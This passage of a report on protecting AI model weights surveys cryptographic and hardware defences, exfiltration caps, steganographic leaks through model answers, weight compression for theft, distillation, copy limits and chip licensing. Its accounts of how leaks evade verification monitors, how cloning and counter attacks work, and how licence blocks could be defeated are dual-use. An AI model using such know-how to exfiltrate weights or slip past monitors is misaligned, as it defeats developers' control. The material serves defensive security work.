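To try a different input, the user would need keys that are no longer available. Copying the tables doesn't help, because the one-time memories supply only one set of input keys. A developer who wants to allow 100 runs has to provide 100 garbled circuits, each with its own one-time memories. This limits the number of runs rather than the number of replicas, a stricter limit than most of the hardware described so far could enforce.

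The tokens for a large model would be small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token of text takes 17 bits, so a 1,000-token prompt would need 17,000 one-time memories. The garbled circuit would be enormous. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes roughly 150 gates of the kind that need a table, and efficient modern methods use 32 bytes for each. That makes 4,800 bytes per multiplication. The example model does about a trillion multiplications for each token, so one token would require

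150 × 32 × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or 4,800 TB. A 1,000-token answer would need 4.8 million TB, and the developer would have to generate and deliver all of it again for the next answer.

### Masking values inside a chip

Secret sharing can also protect a chip from someone who takes physical measurements of it. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, warns that physical attacks remain possible even when a system uses encryption. Masking, mentioned earlier as a way to hide keys, splits each value inside the chip into shares, much as MPC splits values between servers.

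Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner (2003), in *Private Circuits*, worked out how to do this for any circuit. To protect against an attacker who can read any *t* wires at once, their method splits each bit into *m* = 2*t* + 1 shares:

*b* = *b*₁ ⊕ *b*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *b*ₘ

All but one of the shares are random, so an attacker who reads only some of them learns nothing about *b*. To combine two bits with ⊕, the circuit applies ⊕ to each pair of corresponding shares. An AND gate multiplies two bits, so it must multiply every share of one by every share of the other, which takes *m*² multiplications. The circuit also adds fresh random bits so that the partial results reveal nothing. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner proved that *t* probes then give the attacker no information about the secret values.

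The computation required grows with the square of *t*, the number of probes. Protecting against one probe takes 3 shares and 9 small multiplications for each AND gate, while protecting against ten takes 21 shares and 441 multiplications. The proof covers probes on individual wires, but a power measurement picks up faint signals from the whole chip at once. Later work extended the guarantee to power measurements that are noisy enough.

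*A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* (Ashok, Maji and colleagues, 2024) describes a small AI accelerator, built at MIT, that uses a related method. It splits each bit into three shares and arranges the circuits so that no circuit receives all three shares of any input. This makes the chip's power use unrelated to the data. Unlike the 2003 design, the chip doesn't need fresh random bits while it runs, but its designers aim for practical security rather than a full proof of security against probes. The chip also keeps the weights encrypted in outside memory and decrypts them internally, using a key from a PUF built from its own memory cells.

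The researchers found no leak after well over a million measurements, in conditions that favoured the attacker. But with 1-bit inputs, the protected chip did about one-thirteenth as much work per unit of energy as an unprotected version, and about one-sixth as much per unit of area. With 8-bit inputs, which are closer to what language models need, the figures were about one-sixteenth and one-eleventh.

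At that rate, eight B200s would use about 150 kilowatts instead of 9.6. This estimate is probably too high, because accelerators spend much of their energy moving data rather than calculating. Masking would still add far less overhead than homomorphic encryption, but it protects only against measurement, not against an intruder who controls the chip's software.

### Quantum copy-protection

Anyone can copy software stored as ordinary bits, but the laws of physics forbid copying an unknown quantum state. Scott Aaronson (2009), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, proposed encoding a program as a quantum state that its owner could run many times but not turn into two working programs. He showed that this is possible for any function that nobody can learn from its outputs, but only in an idealized setting where everyone has access to a special black box. Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando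 La Placa later showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some of these functions are impossible to protect without the black box. To use a language model protected this way, the owner would also need a quantum computer powerful enough to run it and able to preserve the state between uses.

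## Can weights still leave through the network or the model's answers?

An intruder who has found readable weights on a server still has to get them out of the building. The example model takes up a terabyte, whereas most secrets would fit in an email, so a strict limit on outgoing data could make the theft take months or years. But the limit has to let the model's answers through, and a busy service sends out roughly a terabyte of text every day.

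### A cap on the cable

Redwood Research's 2024 blog post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a data center whose outgoing cable physically can't carry data fast. An intruder who fully controls the software could remove a limit set in software, but couldn't make a slow transmitter send data faster.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests putting several independent meters on the cable. Some would come from unusual manufacturers, so that one hidden circuit couldn't defeat them all. The operator would also have to control the timing of messages, because a pattern of long and short gaps can carry data that a byte counter misses. Guards would have to search everyone for hidden drives on the way out.

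The post's author, who was not a security expert, saw about a 25 percent chance that the scheme would cheaply stop every theft that doesn't breach the data center's physical security. The author saw about a 60 percent chance that upload limits and compression would at least be a useful line of defence. In May 2025 Anthropic listed controls on outgoing bandwidth among its protections against non-state attackers. A cap on uploads doesn't stop an intruder from using the model inside the data center.

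### Weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues make a hardware cap on the rate of outgoing data central to the draft SL5 standard. A company's most sensitive AI work would take place on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would contain the weights and only the systems that need direct access to them, such as those that train, run or study the model. Researchers elsewhere on the network could send requests to an enclave and get answers back, but hardware would limit how fast any data could leave it.

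Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. These rules make it hard to train one model across several sites. In ordinary training, the accelerators combine their proposed changes to the weights after every step, and a full set of changes is about as large as the weights. Sending a one-terabyte set through a cap of 1 MB per second would take 11.6 days, and training takes many thousands of steps.

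Thiergart and colleagues concede that this rule may make training across sites infeasible. They mention one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites work separately and exchange their changes once a day on physical drives.

The draft sets no figure for the cap. Each company is supposed to choose one that makes theft take unacceptably long, given the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. That is plausible for its main use case, a company whose best model works mostly on its own AI research. Such a company could keep the model's lengthy reasoning inside the enclave and send out only the results, but a public chatbot couldn't run on this network.

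### How long a leak takes

The time needed to leak a model is

*T* = *M* / (*c R*)

where *M* is the size of the weights, *c* the factor by which the thief compresses them and *R* the rate at which the thief can send data. For the one-terabyte example model:

| Rate available to the thief | Uncompressed | Compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 11.6 MB per second (1 TB a day) | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 1.2 days |
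| 10 kB per second | 3.2 years | 116 days |

The top row is roughly what a large public service needs. A 2026 blog post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. This figure is very rough because it scales up a smaller company's traffic and assumes two bytes per token. A commenter suggested that each data center produces 1 to 10 TB a day and that a leading model's weights take up 1 to 10 TB. On either estimate, a cap just high enough for normal traffic would allow the weights to be sent out in about a day.

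A cap of 1 MB per second would block more than 90% of such a service's answers. A cap of 10 kB per second would let the data center serve about 100 people at once at 50 tokens per second each, which might be enough for a small research team.

A thief could rarely use the cable's full capacity because, as another commenter pointed out, someone would notice if every request failed for 24 hours. The thief would more likely use the spare capacity that the operator keeps for busy periods, or hide data in some of the answers.

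The time needed also depends on how many servers the thief controls. If 1,000 servers share the terabyte of daily traffic, each sends 1 GB a day. A thief who controls only one server needs 2.7 years to leak the file, but one who controls all 1,000 can finish in a day by having each leak a different thousandth. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack with 10,000 servers, which could be over before anyone had time to react.

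Caps on outgoing bandwidth don't protect small files. A company's private adapter might be only 100 MB, which would take under two minutes to send out at 1 MB per second and under three hours at 10 kB per second.

### Compressing the answers

The operator can lower the cap by making legitimate traffic smaller. Prompts don't need to leave, because the outside server already has them. Redwood Research also proposed compressing the answers with the help of a weaker model that the company could afford to lose:

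1. A server outside the protected area sends the user's prompt in.
2. The protected model writes an answer.
3. A copy of the weaker model, also inside, estimates how likely each token of the answer was. A token with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits to encode, so one that the weaker model thought 90 percent likely takes only 0.15 bits.
4. The outside server reverses the encoding with its own copy of the weaker model and sends the text to the user.

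In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their original size with an ordinary model, and to 9 percent with adapters trained on particular subjects. Both results fall short of the hundredfold compression that Redwood Research thought plausible. At 9 percent, a terabyte a day would fit through a cap of about 1 MB per second. The real saving is probably smaller, because two bytes per token is already more compact than plain text.

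A thief who compresses the weights tenfold would cancel out this gain and again need only about a day. To slow the theft further, the operator has to change the model's answers. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite its answers to maths and coding problems as briefly as possible, the compressed text was 3 to 4 percent of the original size.

They also tried sending only ten bits. A small model outside drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. A copy of the small model inside can generate the same questions, so only the large model's ten replies have to leave. Where the small model had been wrong and the large one right, this corrected 23 to 72 percent of the small model's answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work, since it often did nearly as well when it answered the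 questions itself.

A company that relied on this method would therefore give many users wrong answers to questions its best model could have answered correctly. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* concludes that the method isn't ready for production.

### Compressing the weights

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but those models have to work immediately and run fast. A thief can compress the weights further and repair the damage later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests how much smaller the file can get this way.

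The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the index of the closest pattern in a shared list. For example, if a list has 256 patterns of eight weights each, one byte can stand for eight weights. The method then encodes the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model a little more. The researchers scored the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

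| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model's score barely fell after 14-fold compression, while the larger one's fell 22 points at a lower ratio. However, the researchers repaired the larger model with 50 million tokens of training text, compared with a billion for the smaller one. A billion tokens was only about 0.01 percent of the original training text. Random weights given the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the repair alone didn't create the ability.

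The paper also suggests that 100-fold compression or more may be possible, because Llama 3 70B's weights stayed close to the originals after being compressed to 0.1 bits per weight and then rebuilt. The researchers didn't test whether the rebuilt model could still answer questions.

The example model already uses 8 bits per weight instead of 16, so a thief would gain only half as much from compressing it. Tenfold compression would leave 0.8 bits per weight. The smaller Qwen model's loss grew from about 2 points at 1.15 bits to 8 points at 0.58 bits. A tenfold reduction therefore seems realistic for a thief who can afford the repair, although nobody has published a test on a model as large as the example.

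The researchers estimated how compression would affect a theft through ordinary answers. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights and 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of the data available for hidden content. The full model would take about 16 years to leak, or about six months with 32-fold compression. If the defender had a 0.1 percent chance of noticing each day, compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.3 percent to 83 percent. In reality, the daily chance of detection would probably depend on how much data the thief hid.

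The type of output matters even more than compression. If each account also received one image a day, the uncompressed model would leak in about four months. Adding half an hour each of video and audio would shorten that to under four hours. The paper therefore suggests physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send out images, audio and video.

It also tests three defences:

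- **Weights that are harder to compress.** The researchers trained a model further with a penalty for correlations between its weights. Compressing it became only 3 to 10 percent more costly.
- **Weights that keep changing.** The operator regularly transforms the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together.
- **Hidden labels.** The operator hides a 128-bit label in the weights that records where and when each copy was in use. Labelling one layer took 0.1 seconds, and the label survived fine-tuning. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

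The changing weights rely on a symmetry in the model's attention layers. These layers use two tables, *Q* and *K*, only through the product *Q*ᵀ*K*. The operator can pick any invertible table *O* and replace *Q* with (*O*⁻¹)ᵀ*Q* and *K* with *O K*. The product stays the same:

((*O*⁻¹)ᵀ*Q*)ᵀ (*O K*) = *Q*ᵀ *O*⁻¹ *O K* = *Q*ᵀ*K*

But the thief can use this unchanged product to convert pieces taken at different times into a common form. The researchers got one layer working again with a few dozen training steps, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder. They preferred the hidden label because it is reliable and adds little overhead. The label would help a company trace a stolen model and find the leak, but only after the theft.

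### Data hidden in ordinary answers

A cap can't detect whether an answer contains part of the weights. If the next word could equally well be "big" or "large", a compromised server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and the text would still read normally. Hiding data this way is called steganography.

Rinberg and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, check for it by repeating the model's choices on a trusted server. Models normally pick tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a short starting value called a seed. In one common method, the server chooses the token *i* with the highest value of

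*ℓᵢ* / *τ* + *gᵢ*

where *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for that token, *τ* sets how random the answers are and *gᵢ* is a random number computed from the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can calculate which token should come next. The trusted server reads the finished answer and checks every token, which is faster than writing the answer from scratch. It needs its own copy of the weights, so it has to be inside the protected area too.

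Even an honest server can give a different answer when a prompt is rerun, because accelerators round numbers slightly differently each time. This can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. The checker therefore has to allow some mismatches, and a careful thief can hide data among them. In tests on models with up to 30 billion weights, researchers found that checking could lengthen the time needed to leak the weights from days to months or years.

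*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines the evidence from many answers. Its monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises with suspicious mismatches and falls with answers that have none. The scoring rules give the score no tendency to rise on honest traffic, so the chance that such traffic ever brings it to 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitoring lasts. The operator can therefore check after every answer without pushing the risk of a false alarm above that limit. This guarantee fails if users start asking very different questions or the operator changes the serving software without recalibrating.

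The monitor quickly caught thieves who didn't know the seed. Those who knew it could limit their leaks to near-ties, and some of the slowest of these leaks went undetected. Detection was worst on two mixture-of-experts models, which use different groups of weights for different tokens. Their answers varied more between runs when no data was being leaked.

As with the radio Trojan described earlier, a slow leak through the model's answers is much more useful for stealing keys than for stealing weights. If a thief hides one bit in every 100 tokens, leaking the example model takes 800 trillion tokens. A service that writes 500 billion tokens a day would need more than four years to produce that many, or about five months if the weights were compressed tenfold. A 32-byte decryption key takes only 25,600 tokens, perhaps 50 ordinary answers. The software that writes the answers therefore shouldn't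 be able to read the key.

### Recovering weights from honest answers

Even an uncompromised server reveals something about its model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* recounts that in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's exact final layer using only customer access.

Such attacks exploit the simple form of the last step, in which the model turns an internal list of numbers *h* into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

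*z* = *W h*

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and *h* has 10,000 numbers, then *W* has 100,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Every list of scores *z* is a weighted sum of the same 10,000 columns. An attacker who collects slightly more than 10,000 complete lists will find that the extra ones are weighted sums of the others. This reveals the width of the model, and the lists together determine *W* up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

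That would be a billion weights, or 0.1 percent of the example model. The method doesn't recover the earlier layers' weights, because those layers' results pass through more complicated functions before they affect the scores. A company can make the attack much harder by withholding the scores and sending only the chosen tokens, as the proposed secure weight module would. Customers then lose a convenient way to see how confident the model was in its answer.

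### Imitating the model

Distillation, or training an imitation on a model's answers, doesn't recover any weights. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several versions. The imitator can use the stronger model to produce worked solutions, clean up training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts.

Companies have reported this happening on a large scale. According to CNAS, Anthropic said three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At two bytes per token, that is 300 to 800 GB, close to the size of the example model's weights. A cap on outgoing data wouldn't have stopped this, because each exchange looked like ordinary use. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

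It is much less clear how much the imitators gained. CNAS argues that competitive companies wouldn't go to such trouble if distillation didn't help them, and cites limited measurements by the research group Epoch AI in which it improved scores on particular tests. A proper comparison would require training the same large model with and without the copied answers, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers, but that several other factors, including their own innovation, matter at least as much.

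A stolen model is identical to the original, apart from any damage from compression, and the thief can run it straight away. To make an imitation, a developer has to train a new model, which takes a capable model to start from and enough computing power. The result is usually weaker than the original, especially on subjects that the questions put to the original didn't cover. But the developer owns the new weights and can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and hardware that protects the original has no effect on these copies.

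### What output restrictions cost users

Many US developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because it makes particularly good training material. Users then can't check how the model reached an answer or find where it went wrong. CNAS warns that attackers can still trick models into revealing the reasoning.

Limits on the number of questions slow imitators, but they also affect customers with a lot of legitimate work. Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but users lose some privacy and convenience. An imitator can also spread questions over several companies that offer the same model, so each company sees only part of the pattern.

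Privacy promises make copying even harder to detect. Amazon's cloud service, for example, guarantees customers that it won't share their questions and answers with the companies that developed the models. This may prevent a developer from noticing that someone is copying its model through Amazon. But if developers insisted on inspecting all traffic, the customers with the strongest reasons for secrecy, such as hospitals and law firms, would lose the most.

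### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A rival who learns how a company trains its models may not need the weights either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They cite evidence that such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year's worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

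Limits on outgoing data are almost useless for protecting insights. A page of notes is about 3 kB and would pass through a 10 kB per second cap in a third of a second. Some insights can leak without a network, since an employee can reveal them in a brief conversation or a visitor can read them off a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights, and their experts rated methods that exploit people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

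The main proposed remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people or computers have all of it. At the highest levels of protection, companies would also have to restrict travel, remote work and communication, which would slow the research they are trying to protect. Weight security is still necessary, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. But a company that put its weights in a perfect enclosure could still lose much of its lead if one well-informed researcher talked to a competitor.

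## Can hardware cap the number of copies that run?

Hardware could in principle cap the number of copies that run, provided that the weights have never existed in readable form outside the protected chips. The necessary parts exist separately. Engineers have moved secrets between servers without leaving a usable copy behind, and some commercial processors require a licence to unlock certain functions. But nobody seems to have combined these parts into a working limit on copies of an AI model.

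### Chips, replicas and computing time

A cap can apply to different things, and a cap on one may do little to limit the others.

| What the cap limits | How it could work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Each chip needs its own licence | Which models the chips run, and how many |
| Replicas of one model | Chips can pass on the ability to run the model but not duplicate it | How many conversations each replica serves |
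| Computing time | Each licence covers a set amount of work | Whether a few replicas do the work slowly or many do it quickly |

Suppose a company has licences for eight accelerators with 1,536 GB of memory in total. The accelerators can hold one replica of the example model at one byte per weight. If the company rounds the weights to half a byte each, the same eight licensed chips can hold two replicas, with as much memory left for working data as before.

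A cap on computing time limits the number of copies even less directly. A million accelerator-hours could run one eight-accelerator replica for about 14 years, or 1,000 such replicas for about five days.

### Deleting before copying

The 2018 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, to let a model leave a chip only after the original is gone, would cap replicas. They didn't describe a procedure, but known parts suggest one. The following is a reconstruction, not a published design. Server A holds the model and server B is to receive it:

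1. B creates a temporary key pair and sends A the public key inside a signed attestation.
2. A checks that B is genuine hardware and that its software follows the same transfer rules. Otherwise B could make as many copies as it liked.
3. A stops running the model and encrypts the weights so that only B can decrypt them. It doesn't release this package yet.
4. A erases its own weights and the key to its own encrypted file.
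5. A signs a record that its copy has moved to B, then releases the record and the package together.
6. B checks the record, decrypts the weights and starts the model.

For a short time between steps 3 and 6, neither server can run the model. If A released the package before erasing its key, someone could cut A's power at the right moment and end up with two working copies.

The closest working precedent is the system for moving SGX enclaves in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2018). Before the old machine sends an enclave's secrets, it permanently disables restarting that enclave from its saved data and waits for confirmation that this has worked. The two machines also check that they belong to the same cloud provider. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a similar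 move, in which the old machine stops handling requests before it hands over its data. Intel's TDX likewise stops a virtual machine before exporting the last of its state, according to the online notes *TDX Live Migration*.

### Crashes, backups and the training copy

If server A crashes before step 4, it still has its copy and can start again. After step 5, A is no longer needed, because the encrypted package can sit on an ordinary drive until B is ready. The difficult case is when B never replies, because A can't determine whether the package was lost or B started the model and only its reply was lost.

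In Alder and colleagues' system, the old machine keeps the data after an error until someone fixes the problem or picks another destination. The second option is sensible for most programs, but it could break a cap on replicas. If the first destination did receive the weights, sending them to another server would create a second replica. Under a strict cap, a transfer will therefore sometimes destroy a copy.

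The developer can replace a destroyed copy from a backup, but someone could also use the backup to start an extra copy while the original is still running. The backup's key should therefore stay locked until the original can never run again. A server destroyed in a fire can't sign a record to prove this, so a person has to judge whether the original is gone and might be wrong.

Expiring permissions would help. If each replica has to renew its permission every week, the developer can wait a week after losing contact and then start the backup, knowing that the original has stopped. This works only if the permission expires after a set time, because a permission for a fixed amount of computation could remain valid on an idle server for years.

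The other extra copies come from training. A large run often keeps several replicas in memory at once and regularly saves the weights in case of a crash. Anyone who has a readable saved file can start replicas that no transfer record covers, since A's signed record shows only that A erased its own copy. The protection therefore has to begin during training, with every saved file encrypted so that only protected chips can open it.

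### Old files and monotonic counters

Erasing a model's key from a running server may not stop that server from recovering it later. Servers lose the contents of their memory when the power goes off, so a protected program usually saves its secrets on an ordinary drive. It first seals them, meaning that it encrypts them with a key the chip can derive again from a permanent internal secret. An attacker can copy the sealed file before a transfer and put it back afterwards. The chip then derives the sealing key again, decrypts the file and recovers the model's key.

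A monotonic counter can prevent this. It is a number that only ever goes up and that survives a loss of power. Each time the program seals a file, it raises the counter and writes the new value *c* into the file as a version number *v*. It later accepts the file only if

*v* = *c*

Suppose server A's last sealed file has version number 7. During the transfer, A raises its counter to 8, so the old file no longer works. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) notes that old files should also be blocked because they could bring back software flaws that the developer has since fixed.

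When a program moves to a new machine, its counter has to move with its data. Alder and colleagues showed that otherwise the new machine's counter starts from zero and reaches 1 after the first save. An attacker can then supply a file with version number 1 from the old machine, and the program accepts it. The system Alder and colleagues built deletes the old machine's counter and passes its final value to the new machine, which adds that value to its own counter. If the old counter stood at 7, the new one effectively starts at 7.

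Accelerators would need counters that an attacker can't reset. O'Gara and colleagues point out that flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is slow to write and wears out. If the chip saves the count only once an hour, an attacker might cut the power just before each save so the latest count is lost. A small capacitor could supply enough energy to save it. For rare events, which probably include transfers of a large model, the chip could instead permanently burn one tiny fuse each time.

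### What a counter can't prove

A counter shows which saved file is the latest, but not how many programs are using it. *The Forking Way* (2024) distinguishes between restarting a program from an old file and starting two copies from the current one. In the second case, both copies have a valid file and match the counter.

Intel's SGX does not itself limit how many copies of an enclave can run. Briongos, Karame and colleagues explain in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) that whoever controls the operating system can start the same enclave many times on one machine. If one copy seals a secret, all the others can open it. The researchers examined 72 applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning, including three that used monotonic counters to block old files.

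One application, Proof of Luck, avoided the problem by claiming every counter on the machine when it started. This stopped a second copy from running, but it also blocked any other program that needed a counter. *No Forking Way* (2023) proposes a less disruptive method called CloneBuster. Each enclave repeatedly fills the same small part of the processor's cache (its fast internal memory) and measures how long it takes to read the data back. If a clone is running, the two push each other's data out of the cache, which slows the reads. CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, even with a busy program in the background.

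Large models are harder to clone on one machine because they need so much memory. An eight-accelerator server has no room for a second copy of the example model at one byte per weight. A rack of 72 such accelerators has room for nine eight-accelerator replicas, so the rack's software would need to count the copies itself. That software couldn't use SGX's counters, which Briongos and colleagues say are no longer available in the cloud.

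### Licences that run out

A licence can limit a chip even when nobody can reach it over a network. In its 2024 report, CNAS proposed "operating licenses" for data-center AI chips. A security module on each chip would stop it from working without a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. O'Gara and colleagues describe an offline version, in which the licence is a small signed file that the owner could deliver on a drive:

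1. The licence provider writes a file with the chip's ID, a serial number and the amount of work allowed, and signs it.
2. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored in memory that the owner can't change. This stops the owner from forging licences.
3. The chip checks that the ID is its own, so that one licence can't unlock a thousand chips.
4. The chip checks that the serial number is higher than that of the last licence it used, so that nobody can use a licence twice. This requires a monotonic counter.
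5. A meter counts the work. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, energy or clock cycles. Clock cycles are fairly easy to count and hard to fake. At two billion cycles per second, a one-day licence would cover about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ cycles.

An owner who expects the provider to stop issuing licences could stockpile them and use them later. Expiry dates would prevent this, but the chip would need a trustworthy clock. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might slow the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

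Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, so the basic mechanism is commercially practical. But attackers have more to gain from breaking it on AI accelerators, because unlocking stolen ones may let them use a leading AI model, while cheating Intel saves only the price of a function. CNAS suggests starting with firmware updates for exported chips and strengthening the hardware in later generations.

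### The guarantee processor

FlexHEG could enforce more detailed rules than a simple licence. Its guarantee processor can inspect, encrypt or block data passing between the accelerator and the outside world, and can stop the accelerator from carrying out an instruction. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the processor into the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to the network, because other companies might be able to do this without the chip maker's help.

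Under one possible rule, if a model was trained with more than a set amount of computation, the guarantee processor exports the model's weights only in encrypted form, and only other chips with guarantee processors can decrypt them. To apply the rule, the processors have to track how much computation went into the model. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, each processor attaches a signed receipt to its results, and the next processor adds its own work to the total. The developer can also restrict decryption to fewer chips, such as those of a particular customer.

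This rule would cover the training copy if every chip used in training had a guarantee processor. It limits where the weights can go, but the developer could still send the same encrypted file to 10,000 approved servers and start a replica on each. To cap the number of replicas, the guarantee processors would also have to follow something like the delete-before-copy procedure.

Another rule would limit how many chips can work together. Chips in an agreed group could exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with other chips. An exception would allow fast backups that only the same group can decrypt, which protects the backups but makes them useless if the whole group is destroyed. At one byte per weight, a limit of five 192 GB accelerators would prevent the example model from running at a useful speed, while a limit of eight would allow one replica per group. Petrie and colleagues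 acknowledge that developers could partly evade such limits by splitting a model into sections that communicate very little.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could also enforce a licence for the whole chip by blocking the accelerator unless a firmware update arrives about every three months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that chips could be designed not to run when they are too far from a trusted landmark, which would make them much less useful to a thief.

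### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

If a chip relies on a single security module, an attacker who defeats that module controls the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each accelerator. Each block controls an essential part of the chip's work, such as an addition circuit or a switch that directs data left or right. If the block has no valid licence, that part stops.

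Each block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number for one-time use, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
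5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The nonce makes old licences useless, because each licence must match a new random number. With a million chips, 1,000 blocks on each and two licences a day for each block, the issuer would sign about 3.7 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would then be about 1 in 10²⁶. The block stores only a public key, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

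Most of each block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie puts the whole block at under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

Together, the 10,000 blocks would use 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. NVIDIA says its newer Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, so the blocks would use about 0.12 percent of them. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), Rubin has two pieces of silicon, each around 800 square millimetres. If the blocks were as densely packed as the rest of the chip, all 10,000 would fit in about 2 square millimetres.

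Communication might be more of a problem than chip area. Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes each take up 160 kB per chip. If 100,000 chips renewed their licences daily, they would send out 16 GB a day, or about 185 kB per second on average. The strictest cap on outgoing data considered earlier would allow only 10 kB per second. Nonces also look random, as encrypted weights do, so a thief could disguise stolen weights as extra licence requests. Petrie acknowledges this concern, especially for data centers with no outside connection. The operator could issue licences inside the building, but an intruder there might then steal the signing key.

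### When redundancy helps

Defenders usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one success. Petrie's design reverses this, because the attacker has to defeat nearly all the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If an attack on one block succeeds with probability *p*, and each attempt is independent, the chance of defeating all *n* blocks is

*p*ⁿ

Even with a 99 percent success rate on each block, an attacker would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 blocks without a failure. An attacker could try to rewire the blocks with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material on a very small scale, but at one hour per block, 10,000 blocks would take almost 14 months per chip. The most common ion-beam tools are also too coarse for the smallest features of modern accelerators.

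The formula stops applying if one attack can affect many blocks at once. Petrie discusses several such attacks and possible defences:

- **Stealing the signing key.** The thief could issue unlimited licences without touching a chip. The issuer could require several parties to sign together and use different keys for different batches of chips.
- **Finding a design flaw.** If all the blocks have the same design, the same trick could work on each of them. The chip could mix several designs.
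- **Avoiding the blocks.** An attacker might write software that uses only circuits no block controls. The designers would have to check that every useful path through the chip passes through several blocks.
- **Disturbing the power supply.** A brief voltage dip might make many blocks skip a check together. The blocks could make their checks at random times and reset their allowances when they detect a dip.
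- **Disabling a shared voltage source.** Some blocks could use a counter instead of random nonces, and would burn an antifuse to record each licence. This takes a high voltage, which several blocks would probably share. If an attacker cut it off, the count would stay the same and an old licence might work again.
- **Changing the chip at the factory.** Someone could weaken every block before manufacture. Inspectors would have to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the design.

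Mixing designs would also help if someone broke the signature method. Petrie suggests including some blocks that use no cryptography. Each would store 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and each licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. An attacker who had recorded 100 licences would know up to half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 for a typical new licence. Petrie estimates that guessing them would take about a year at one guess per second.

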